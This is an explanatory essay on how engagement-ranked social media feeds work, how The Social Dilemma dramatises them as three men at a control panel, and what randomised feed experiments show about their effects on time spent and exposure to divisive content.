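# How film and fiction turn attention-seeking algorithms into characters

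## How a feed built for engagement works

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts, videos or products each user sees. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (Twitter until 2023) all run one, and no employee picks the posts for a particular person. Most of these systems order items by expected engagement, where engagement means recorded user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, comments and shares.

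Films and novels need characters, but the software behind a feed has none, and writers have handled this in several ways. *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary with acted scenes, represents the software as three men at a control panel. Dave Eggers's novel *The Circle* (2013) has ambitious company heads. "Nosedive" (2016), an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, has a rating system and no villain, while two other episodes, "Hated in the Nation" (2016) and "Smithereens" (2019), have founders who have lost control of what they built. How much each device misleads an audience depends on what the software does and where people make choices within it.

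### Between opening the app and seeing a post

When a user opens the app, the company's servers have to respond before the user notices a wait. They don't have time to score every post on the service, so a quick, rough step called candidate generation narrows the pool first. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who pieced the process together for the Knight First Amendment Institute in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), says this step usually leaves a few hundred posts. X, which published a version of its code in January 2026, draws candidates from accounts the user follows and from posts elsewhere on the platform that a model selects as promising. In *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger who read X's code with the help of an AI tool put the number at a few thousand candidates per request, so it seems to vary a good deal between services.

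A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or finish watching each candidate, among other actions. X's model makes about sixty such estimates per post, by the blogger's count. The estimates are based on how similar users responded to similar posts. Two users count as similar mainly because they engaged with the same things, and two posts because the same people engaged with them. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to over half a million videos.

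Feed ranking involves very little psychology. Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but according to Narayanan their expertise helps with the design of the apps' interfaces, while the ranking models mostly look for patterns in behaviour. The models' predictions are accurate in aggregate, over millions of people, but not in individual cases. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts the system recommends, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

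Next the software combines the estimates into a single score for each post, sorts the posts by score, and makes some corrections. On X, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score and a third 43.75%, so that one account cannot fill the screen. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. The software keeps 50 posts, and the user gets 35 of them. The other 15 are spares, because separate visibility rules remove some posts after ranking.

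The servers also log what the user does with the result. Platforms rely most on the signals that take the least effort from users, because those are the most plentiful. YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on completed watches instead of thumbs-up clicks because they had orders of magnitude more watches. Engineers then retrain the model on the new logs. They have to account for each post's position, because people look more closely at posts near the top, so a click on the first post partly reflects its placement. Each ranking also influences later ones, because it determines which posts can collect the reactions that shape the model's next predictions.

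### The ranking score

The number by which a feed orders its items is its ranking score, and it is usually a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(reshare) + …

Each P is the model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely this user is to take that action on this post. Each w is a weight that sets how much that action counts. Weights for unwelcome actions, such as reporting a post, are negative. Facebook's version also adjusts the sum for affinity, a measure of how close the user is to the person who posted.

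In this invented example, a feed ranks a cousin's holiday photo against a stranger's angry post about parking charges to decide which goes at the top for one user. A like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 30. Only the weight of a reshare changes.

| | Holiday photo | Parking post |
|---|---|---|
| P(like) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| P(comment) | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| P(reshare) | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Score if a reshare weighs 30 | 0.20 + 0.60 + 0.06 = **0.86** | 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.60 = **1.10** |
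| Score if a reshare weighs 1.5 | 0.20 + 0.60 + 0.003 = **0.803** | 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.03 = **0.53** |

The parking post comes first with the higher weight, and the photo comes first with the lower one. The order flips at a weight of about 16.7. Someone changed only the weight, while the user, the posts and the predictions stayed the same. The same change would reorder the feeds of everyone else on the service. Narayanan reports that Facebook used both weights for reshares, setting a weight of 30 in 2018 and cutting it to 1.5 in 2020.

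### Weights that became public

In late 2017, Facebook users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before, according to internal documents Rachel Metz reviewed for *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. That December, the company quickly settled on a new metric for its 2018 formula, "meaningful social interactions". The company said it wanted to show people more from friends and family and less from brands and media.

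The weights became public in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal papers. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* reproduces the *Wall Street Journal*'s list: one point for a like; five for a reaction emoji, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation; and thirty for a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP. Narayanan's figure of 30 for a reshare therefore seems to apply only where the user added something. Further multipliers depended on how the two people were connected. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* dates the five-to-one rate for emoji to 2017. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes one more step than tapping "like" and so signals a stronger impression. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that the full system used more than 10,000 variables and that the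 average post scored a few hundred points, though some reached a billion.

Twitter published its ranking code in 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. Now called X, the company released new code in January 2026, followed on May 15 by a version that outsiders could run from end to end (X, 2026). A much larger release in August included the weights. X held back the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules because it expected spammers to exploit them (Kumari, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*).

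The positive weights for 2023 below come from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, and the negative ones come from PostEverywhere, a marketing vendor that cites Twitter's documentation. Social Media Today reported the 2026 figures.

| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | about 1 |
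| Reply | 13.5 | about 5 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |
| Milder objections | −74 (show less often, mute or block) | −59 mute, −43 not interested, −31 block |

The 2023 code gave its largest positive weight, 75, to a reply that the post's author would engage with. The largest positive weight that Social Media Today listed in August 2026, about 20, was for copying a post's link to share it elsewhere.

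*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that these weights multiply predictions about what one viewer will do, not counts of what other people did. Social Media Today misreads them as points per action, and a false claim has spread that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Rare actions need large weights to have any influence. If the model predicts a 1 in 2,000 chance that a viewer will report a post, the penalty is 234 × 0.0005, or about 0.12, roughly as much as a 23% chance of a like would add.

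Less is public about the other large platforms. When Narayanan wrote in 2023, YouTube ranked by expected watch time, and TikTok's documentation named watching a video to the end as a strong signal. Even X's disclosure covers only the hand-set part of the formula. A neural network produces the probabilities, and a researcher interviewed in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* argued that decisions are moving into networks that the company's own engineers do not understand. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* made the related point about the 2023 code that two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. The code therefore only partly shows what a feed will favour.

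### What engagement stands in for

Companies want advertising revenue, users who are content enough to come back, and sometimes civic benefits. Software cannot use these goals to choose the next post, because nobody can measure how a single post affects them. It can record clicks and comments immediately, so engineers build the feed to increase engagement instead. Engagement is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity used in place of what the system's makers or users want.

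Engagement can be a good proxy for how much users value ordinary posts but a poor one for the highest-scoring posts, which are the ones a ranking system shows. Suppose that engagement with a post is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts, how much the user values it and how much it provokes them, and that provocation has twice the standard deviation of value. Then, for a post that scores five units above average, one unit comes from value and four from provocation, on average. A feed that picks the top few dozen posts out of thousands will show posts that users value slightly more than average and that provoke them much more than average. The result is worse if provocative posts also tend to be valued less. In this example, if the correlation between the two parts is below −0.5, selecting more strictly for engagement lowers the average value of the posts shown. Posters widen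 the gap between engagement and value by producing more of whatever scores well.

Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, which filled the site with misleading and sexualised thumbnails. It then switched to ranking them by watch time.

Facebook's case is better documented. A staff member warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, according to beSpacific's extract from the Post's report, and in 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic or low-quality material. Another report from that year, summarised by Nieman Lab, found that the new metric had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns. By Narayanan's account, Facebook also realised in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely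 to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and it cut the reshare weight the next year. But it left the weight on comments high, and starting an argument is a dependable way to get comments. Narayanan thinks it quite possible that this fix backfired too, but he cannot confirm it because there are fewer leaked documents from after that date.

Ziv Epstein and colleagues compared the X feeds of 715 American users with those users' answers to a standard survey of personal values. The ranking was more likely to amplify posts at odds with a user's stated values than posts in line with them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). This is probably because people reply to posts that annoy them, and the formula counts replies as interest. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let participants choose which values their feed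 should favour and re-ranked their posts to match. The new order had no correlation with the old one, though this finding depends on how accurately a language model labelled the values in each post. Users do seem aware of the difference between what engages them and what they value. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished what draws engagement from what they thought an ideal feed should put first. It is harder to establish whether such feeds change the people who read them.

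### Where people decide

People act at several points in this process, and the record names some of them.

- Managers choose the metric. YouTube's move to watch time and Facebook's to "meaningful social interactions" were both decisions of this kind.
- Product and engineering staff set the weights. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, answered the study of 715 users by saying that angry replies had indeed been causing people to see more ragebait, and that the company had just given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts. He claimed a large drop in ragebait as a result, which the reporter at Engadget, in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, did not see in their own feed. The published code, on the blogger's reading, adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two users follow each other, so the real change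 is fourfold.
- Staff write the rules that apply outside the sum, such as X's discount for unfollowed accounts. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* notes one from 2023 that could double a paying subscriber's score among strangers and quadruple it among followers.
- Managers approve or reject changes after tests on users.
- Executives set revenue targets. The formulas above contain no term for money, and how a quarterly target becomes a goal for a ranking team is much less well documented than the weights are. The connection runs through engagement, since a user who keeps returning sees more advertisements.

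Engineers usually test a change to the feed with an A/B test. They give the new version to a randomly selected group of users, leave a control group on the old one, and compare measures such as how many people in each group open the app on a given day. This method is good at catching changes that irritate people within a week or two. It is worse at catching slow effects, because a company makes so many changes that it can seldom keep one test running for six months. Facebook did run a long test on notifications, and found that sending more of them raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. An A/B test can't detect harm to a whole society, such as damage to an election, because the harm affects the control group too.

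The rest happens automatically. No person chooses which posts a given user sees or estimates the chance that she will reply to them, and no one has to decide that angry posts should travel further than calm ones. In 2010 Facebook's staff still set by hand how much a photo counted against a line of text. By 2018 a model learned such preferences from the logs, separately for each user, and the engineers kept fewer controls. Diffuse optimization is a useful name for harm or change that results from many small automated choices and company decisions, none of them intended to produce it. An expert quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) applies the idea to politics, arguing that Musk no longer needs programmers to write his views into the code, because a model that has learned that anger holds attention will favour the populist right without being told to. The expert proposes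 a mechanism but does not measure its effect, and the company has also adjusted reach by hand, as it did with the subscriber boost of 2023.

Engineers can change a great deal with one number, but they are bad at foreseeing what will change. The evidence fits this claim better than Narayanan's broader view that they have very little control over the effects of their systems. Sometimes, though, a company does learn the effects. Early in 2021 Facebook trained models on user surveys to recognise posts that were "bad for the world", having found that posts with wide reach were more likely to fall into that class. The first version suppressed objectionable material, but people opened the app less often, and the company put a weaker version into service. Nobody at Facebook picked which of the remaining posts each user saw, but the company knew what the stronger model could do when it chose the weaker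 one.

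## The three men at the control panel in The Social Dilemma

*The Social Dilemma* is a docudrama built around interviews with former employees of Facebook, Google, Twitter and similar companies, along with academics and critics. Between the interviews, actors play a fictional American family whose teenage son, Ben, spends more and more time on his phone. The other acted scenes take place in a control room, where three men at a panel watch Ben and decide what his phone will show him next. The three men, all played by Vincent Kartheiser, stand for the algorithms behind Ben's feed.

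A ranking model only estimates how likely a user is to take some action, but *The Social Dilemma* personifies it as three men, all played by Vincent Kartheiser, who have wishes and make plans. When Ben is choosing an emoji, one of them hopes for the eggplant and is disappointed when Ben picks the flame. When Ben stops using his phone, they work out how to get him back. They also sigh, tease each other and celebrate.

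The men match three goals that many technology companies have, according to Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google and the film's main interviewee. An unofficial transcript of the film (Scraps from the Loft, 2020) labels the men sometimes by goal, sometimes by colour and sometimes just as "AI", but readers can match the labels using the scenes in which all three speak.

| Goal, as Harris describes it | Colour label | What the man does |
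|---|---|---|
| Engagement: keep the user scrolling | Blue | Picks videos, including political ones |
| Growth: bring users back and get them to invite friends | Green | Finds similar users and picks a notification to win Ben back |
| Advertising: make as much money as possible along the way | Yellow | Auctions the chance to show Ben an advertisement |

Ranking software combines competing aims into one score by giving each a weight. The three men discuss their aims, so the audience hears what each one wants. The advertising man has no counterpart in the ranking formulas that have become public.

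### Ben's story

Ben, played by Skyler Gisondo, lives with his mother, his stepfather and two sisters. Isla, who is 11, already has a phone, while Cassandra, an older teenager, has chosen not to have one.

The men first speak just after Aza Raskin, who helped start Mozilla Labs, explains that companies build models to predict what people will do and that whoever has the best model wins. One man notices that Ben is scrolling more slowly and is close to his average session length. The man cuts back on advertisements and on posts from friends and family. The engagement man tries a compilation of "epic fails". Ben keeps watching, and the men line up another video with a sneaker advertisement before it.

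Harris's commentary alternates with the three men's lines. He first describes what "they" know about users, then switches to the first person: "I can predict what kinds of emotions tend to trigger you." The engagement man speaks next, delighted with the clip he has found, so he seems to be finishing Harris's thought. Machine Vision's *The Social Dilemma (AI manipulates Ben)*, an entry in a research database, lists Harris's line next to one of the men's without naming either speaker.

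In the next scene, at school, Ben's friends urge him to go and talk to a girl called Rebecca. The men see from his calendar that he is on a break, and one asks, "Want me to nudge him?" Ben's phone buzzes with a notification that his friend Tyler has just joined and a suggestion to send a wave. The men then see from GPS data that Rebecca is nearby and send Ben one of her posts. He is on his phone even though she is close enough to talk to.

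The advertising man now declares Ben "primed for an ad" and holds an auction with 468 bidders. A hair wax called Deep Fade wins at 3.262 cents for an impression, which is one showing of an ad to one person. Advertisers normally count impressions by the thousand, and a thousand at that rate would cost $32.62. The man says "We sold Ben," although the advertiser has bought only one chance to show him an ad.

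After the auction, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who wrote a book urging people to delete their social media accounts, says that whenever two people connect online, a "sneaky third person" is paying to manipulate them. Lanier means the advertiser, but the hair-wax company never appears on screen. The audience has just watched three men come between Ben and Rebecca, so many viewers will probably take the men to be the third person.

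A later exchange shows that the control room represents notifications and other design features as well as ranking. Jeff Seibert, who ran consumer product at Twitter, asks why an email announcing that a friend has tagged you in a photo doesn't include the photo. The answer is that you have to visit the site to see it. After Ben comments on something of Rebecca's, the men in the control room show him the dots that mean she is typing, "so we don't lose him", and offer him emojis when he stops writing.

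Only some of what the men do, such as choosing the next video, resembles the work of a ranking model. They also make choices that in reality were made by human designers, who don't appear in the control room, such as leaving the photo out of the email and letting users see the dots.

Ben's mother locks the family's phones in a Kitchen Safe, a container with a timer, so that they can talk over dinner. Isla smashes it open, and Ben's screen breaks. His mother offers to pay for a new screen if he can leave his phone alone for a week, and Ben accepts.

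Harris then describes a contest between an ancient human brain and the thousands of engineers and supercomputers on the other side of the screen. "Who's gonna win?" he asks. The film cuts to the control room, where the advertising man asks, "How are we losing?" The men can't find Ben. They wonder whether they showed him too many posts from friends or too many advertisements, and they switch to "resurrection mode".

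The growth man finds 13,694 people in Ben's region who behave just like him. The engagement man calculates that political videos from a movement called the Extreme Center have a 62.3% chance of engaging Ben in the long term, but he doesn't think that is good enough to lead with. The growth man suggests a notification about Ben's ex-girlfriend Ana and her new friend instead. Ben used to like everything Ana posted, then stopped, and the notification has a 92.3% chance of bringing him back. They send it, and Ben picks up his phone.

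This scene comes closest to how recommendation works. Real systems also base their predictions on similar users and compare the estimates. The first percentage is the chance that Ben stays engaged for a long time, and the second is the chance that he comes back at all. Before a formula could compare the two, someone at the company would have to decide how much each outcome was worth. The scene leaves out that decision, and the men just pick the higher number.

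With Ben back, the advertising man says it is time to make money again. The growth man asks the others whether they ever wonder if "the feed is good for Ben". Both say no, he chuckles, and "I Put a Spell on You" starts to play.

The exchange is half right about the software. A model trained only to predict clicks and comments has no estimate of what is good for the user. The men are callous because they consider that question and dismiss it, which such a model can't do. The people who run a company's feed can ask it, as Facebook's did about posts that were "bad for the world".

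The men next show Ben videos from the Extreme Center, a movement with vague aims. Its vlogger complains about lies on both sides, and the film presumably uses an invented name to avoid accusing a real party. Cassandra calls the videos propaganda and tells Ben to go to soccer practice, but he stays on his phone. Rebecca invites him for a snack and gives up when he barely answers.

Guillaume Chaslot, who worked on recommendations at YouTube, says polarization is extremely efficient at keeping people online. In the control room, the man in charge of engagement calls the Extreme Center content "brilliant". This time 840 bidders compete to show Ben an ad, and a weapons manufacturer pays 4.35 cents for the impression, a third more than the hair wax advertiser paid. The men decide to promote rallies near his home. They sell another impression for 3.4 cents as Ben gets more involved in the movement.

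Ben goes to a rally, which turns violent when counter-protesters arrive. Cassandra, who doesn't own a phone, goes to look for him, and riot police detain them both. Soon afterwards, Harris tells a hearing that these products affect everyone, including people who don't use them.

The men in the control room keep working after the arrest. The growth man wants to suggest Flat Earth Football Club, and the engagement man tells him to leave out sports updates because Ben "doesn't engage". Ben was on the soccer team before he started spending his afternoons watching the videos. The line is a joke about a real feedback loop, in which the software learns from behaviour that its own earlier recommendations helped to produce.

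The men never discuss Isla, who becomes depressed after another user criticises her appearance online. Her scenes run alongside the film's most alarming statistics, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's figures on the rise in self-harm and suicide among American girls, yet the filmmakers evidently didn't think this part of the story needed the three men.

Near the end, the men's voices distort and break off in mid-sentence. The three merge into one, the figure of Ben in the control room becomes a human being, and the two look at each other. The console goes quiet. In the transcript, the AI sighs and its last word is "Hello". Irina Raicu writes in *‘The Social Dilemma’ Is a Half-Missed Opportunity* that some viewers may not realise the men are software until they "glitch" in this scene, and perhaps not even then.

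### The figure in the control room

Until that last scene, the Ben in the control room is an avatar of him that the men watch and test. Machine Vision's entry calls it a hologram and points out that the film shows the software as real humans and the human as an image. According to The Social Dilemma's *FAQ*, the avatar represents the "digital model of you" that every big platform builds from all the information it collects and constantly tests to see what works. The makers cite a 2016 ProPublica report of some 29,000 criteria for each Facebook user. The film's director gave a figure of hundreds of thousands of data points per person in a talk transcribed in Mizuho's *Speaker Series with Jeff Orlowski, Award-Winning Filmmaker and Founder of Exposure Labs* (2021).

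Harris compares this model to a voodoo doll. The comparison fits the control room, where whatever the men try on the avatar soon affects the boy. It fits a feed less well, because a model can estimate how likely Ben is to open a notification, but that doesn't give anyone control over whether he does. Companies run their A/B tests on large groups of users, which is what Sandy Parakilas, a former Facebook employee, means when he says in the film, "We're all lab rats."

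The avatar also makes Ben's data look like a complete copy of one boy. A platform has something closer to a long list of his reactions, which it can compare with other people's. The line about the 13,694 similar users conveys this better than the hologram. A crowd of strangers would have accurately shown where the predictions come from, but it would have been hard to cast or to care about.

### How the makers built the control room

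Jeff Orlowski had made two documentaries about climate change, *Chasing Ice* and *Chasing Coral*, before he began working on a film about social media in 2017. He and Harris had both gone to Stanford, and Harris led him to other people who had worked in the industry. Orlowski said in Westword's *The Social Dilemma Explores the Nightmare That Is Social Media* that the filmmakers recorded interviews for about a year before the idea of the control room came up. He wanted to show what happens on the other side of the screen, where there is little to film.

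His model was *Inside Out*, the Pixar film in which the emotions in a girl's head are characters who work at a console. "We often referenced Inside Out, and wanted to do that for the phone," he said in Filmmaker's *Human Experience is the New Fossil Fuel*. When Westword's interviewer called the result a malicious version of Pixar's film, he agreed. Unlike Pixar's emotions, which are part of the girl and care about what happens to her, Kartheiser's men are outside Ben, don't work for him, and are interested in him only for the numbers.

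The panel also likely draws on technology executives' accounts of adjusting their platforms. In the film, Tim Kendall, Facebook's former director of monetization, recalls discussions there about giving Mark Zuckerberg dials for the number of users in a country or the amount of advertising. In Science & Film's *Director Jeff Orlowski on The Social Dilemma*, Orlowski said one of the things that scared him most was hearing from Twitter and Facebook executives that they could turn up revenue when they were short of a quarterly target. A ranking weight is somewhat like one of these dials. But Kendall's dials were meant for a chief executive, whereas no executive appears in the film's control room, and the three men work the panel without taking orders from anyone.

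Orlowski wrote the script with Davis Coombe and Vickie Curtis. Curtis had a degree in contemporary performance and had taught high school for four years, where she learned to explain big issues to teenagers through stories, according to Connecticut College. Coombe also edited the film, and he won Emmys for both jobs in 2021, according to the Television Academy's *Davis Coombe*. He therefore helped write the men's lines and decided which interviews they would interrupt, which probably helps explain closely matched cuts like the one from "Who's gonna win?" to "How are we losing?"

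The writing took many months because the documentary kept changing. Whenever the team moved or replaced an interview, the acted story that depended on it had to change too. To see whether the two would fit, they hired an artist to storyboard every acted scene and cut the drawings into the documentary. Members of the post-production team recorded a voiceover describing the action. The filmmakers could then watch a rough version of the whole film and rewrite the script before hiring a crew, and they kept changing it during the shoot, as Orlowski said in The Moveable Fest's *Jeff Orlowski on How Society Got Too Entangled*.

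Some of the plot came from the interviews. Kendall had told the filmmakers that he used a Kitchen Safe to keep away from his phone, and they gave one to Ben's mother. The film also shows the real product, in footage from an episode of the television show *Shark Tank*, close to the fictional one. The filmmakers included the family to reach as many people as possible, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Behind the Curtain on The Social Dilemma* (2021), which puts the film's audience at more than 100 million. Harris co-founded the organisation, so it has an interest in the film's success.

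The crew shot the acted scenes in November 2019 and had two months to finish them, including many visual effects, before the film premiered at Sundance on January 26, 2020. Mark Crawford's music had to connect the interviews, drama, animation and archive footage. He told Wiebe (2021) that it was "a way to gently guide the audience" through them. The cuts between Harris and the men are abrupt in the script, and a continuous score softens them.

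After Sundance the filmmakers had planned small edits. Then the pandemic began, and in March and April they added a scene on false claims about the virus before they finished editing. Netflix released the film on September 9.

The pandemic passage itself caused a misunderstanding. While Harris talks about rumours, the audience sees people pulling down a pole. The clip shows protesters in Hong Kong attacking a "smart" lamp post over surveillance, but other people later passed it off online as an attack on a 5G tower. After viewers asked about the shot, The Social Dilemma's makers explained on the film's website that they had chosen it as an example of misinformation. The film shows images over people's words throughout, and here viewers could easily take the image as proof of what Harris was saying.

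### No bad guy, and three of them

Several interviewees deny that anyone planned the harm. Before the title appears, Seibert says he deeply believes that nobody intended these consequences. Lynn Fox, who worked at Apple, Google and Twitter, adds, "There's no one bad guy." When the interviewer asks what the problem is, the film shows one person after another sighing, swallowing or struggling to begin. Raicu considers this montage misleading, because the same people go on to answer at length. The montage still leaves the audience waiting for a culprit, and the film soon shows three men manipulating a teenager.

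The contrast between the interviews and the drama comes up again during Ben's political phase. Harris says of YouTube's conspiracy videos that nobody wants this to happen and that it is simply what the recommendation system is doing. Some scenes later, the men at the control panel do want it to happen, and they admire the Extreme Center videos and arrange for Ben to see more of them. Near the end, Joe Toscano, who worked at Google, says he doesn't think "these guys set out to be evil" and blames the business model.

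Just after the men go into resurrection mode, the film interrupts its least literal scene with interviews that give its most literal account of the technology. Justin Rosenstein, who helped to invent Facebook's like button, says that "even talking about 'an AI' is just a metaphor", and describes huge rooms of connected computers running many different programs. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist, says that an algorithm works towards somebody's definition of success, which for a company is usually profit. Seibert explains that people give the computer a goal and it learns how to reach it, getting slightly better at choosing posts every day, but that "no one really understands" how it does so.

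Together, these three describe diffuse optimization quite well. Within a few sentences, though, Bailey Richardson, an early Instagram employee, says the algorithm "has a mind of its own", and Parakilas says these systems control us more than we control them. Right after the audience has heard that an AI is a metaphor, the film goes back to dramatizing that metaphor, with a whirring console and the growth man reporting on Ben's 13,694 doubles.

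Raicu blames this on the filmmakers, who in her view contradicted the experts they had interviewed. Her criticism fits Rosenstein and Fox, but Harris and Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook, personify the technology as freely as the script does, and the control room roughly matches their descriptions. Harris contrasts social media with a bicycle, which waits for someone to use it. He says that social media "has its own goals" and uses people's psychology against them to pursue those goals. Later he calls the platforms "digital Frankensteins". McNamee asks viewers to imagine that they are playing against an artificial intelligence that can anticipate their next move.

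Other interviewees do talk about people's intent. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, says in an archive clip that the inventors of these services knew they were exploiting a human weakness "and we did it anyway". His remark is hard to reconcile with Seibert's, and the film doesn't try. How the film divides blame between founders, business model and software is a separate question from how it portrays the software.

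The speakers also had limited control over where the film placed their words. Harris's line that technology's power over human weakness is "checkmate on humanity" comes right after Ben's relapse, when Cassandra has had to wake him for school. According to Raicu, Harris told a reporter that in his original talk the line followed a passage about deepfakes, which the film leaves out. The reporter also asked him whether it made sense to show three men at the control panel when no cabal exists. Harris said that he saw the point, and that he was answering as a subject of the film, not its director.

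Orlowski, the film's director, knew that no person does this work. In the 2021 talk that Mizuho published, he explained feeds to his host, John Buchanan, by speaking as the algorithm and asking how he could get "John" to stay for 14 minutes instead of 12. A few sentences later, he added that automated algorithms work this out, not an engineer. In the film, a different person, Rosenstein, makes that correction partway through, and then the three men return and get Ben back.

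## Does a feed do to people what it does to Ben?

Ben's story in *The Social Dilemma* implies that real feeds keep people on their phones for longer, steer them towards extreme content, change their politics and make them unhappy. Researchers can test these claims much as companies run A/B tests, by altering the feeds of randomly chosen users.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment run with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, the researchers replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that didn't need the company's help, because X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. The researchers paid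 participants to stay on the one they were assigned.

Two other teams wrote browser extensions that reorder posts after the platform sends them but before the user sees them, which lets researchers test rankings that no platform offers. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five rankings, most of them designed to reduce political hostility, in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). The number of volunteers for the 2020 study comes from a news report, *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023).

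| Experiment | Platforms | Participants | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | About 40,000 | 3 months, 2020 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | 4,965 | 7 weeks, 2023 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | 1,256 | 10 days, the last 7 with altered feeds, 2024 |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit, X | 9,386 | 6 months, 2024–25 |

Many of the results are in standard deviations, a unit that lets readers compare results from different scales. A rise of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 55th percentile.

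### Time on the app

Ranked feeds hold people for longer than chronological ones. Guess and colleagues found that users with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram and were less active there. Some of the time they freed up went to competing apps. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that time on TikTok rose by 36% (2.19 hours over the whole study) and time on YouTube by 20% (5.63 hours). Even the YouTube increase is under four minutes a day.

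A companion experiment on Facebook kept the ranking but removed reshared posts. The control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American user. The group without reshares spent 64% more than the average user, or about 5% less than the control group.

On X, the effect of switching feeds depended on which feed people started with. Gauthier and colleagues moved some participants from the chronological feed to the ranked one, and 82.1% of them went on using X at least as much as before, compared with 76.8% of those who kept the chronological feed. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one lowered their engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

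The men in the control room rely on provocation to keep Ben watching, but the evidence gives this part of the film less support. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts up or down, time spent on X did not change measurably. The five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested cut active time by an average of 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. Outsiders with a browser extension could not have raised time on X if its own ranking had already been getting as much time as possible out of users. The extension worked only on desktop computers, though, and most people use social media on their phones.

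These experiments changed the posts in a feed but not the notifications, so they don't test whether a notification can bring someone back, as a message about Ben's ex-girlfriend does in the film. In Facebook's own long test, extra notifications lowered engagement over a year, which suggests that winning users back is harder than the film makes it look.

### Extreme content

The best evidence that ranking favours hostile posts comes from Twitter before it became X. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the engagement ranking with a chronological feed and asked users about the tweets. The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets that attacked the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political tweets the ranking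 had picked.

The same team looked at what would happen if the feed followed users' stated preferences instead. Angry, partisan and hostile tweets became less common, but users might also have seen more tweets that agreed with their views. A feed that gave Ben what he said he wanted could therefore have been politer and still one-sided.

It is less clear that hostility itself causes the extra reach. On X in 2024, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw. An engagement ranking could raise that share just by favouring political posts in general.

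Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see under each setting. Posts by political activists were 27.4% more common in the ranked feed, and posts by news organisations were 58.1% less common. Conservative posts gained 19.9%, compared with 3.1% for liberal posts. Yet entertainment accounts gained more places in the feed than activists did. Ben's feed, by contrast, starts with "epic fails" and ends with politics.

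Compared with Facebook's ranked feed, the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds but cut uncivil content by almost half, according to Iyer.

The experiment's reliability has since come into question. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the election, while the experiment was running. Some were meant to make unreliable news less visible. The ranked feed was the control condition, so the control changed partway through, and the original paper did not report this. Jackson (2024) noted in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that the objection appeared as a letter in *Science*, which had also published the experiment.

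Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. The experiment had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the periods they studied only partly overlap. As a rough estimate, undoing the 24% fall would shrink the gap to about 22%, so the ranked feed would still show less untrustworthy content, but the difference would be about half as large.

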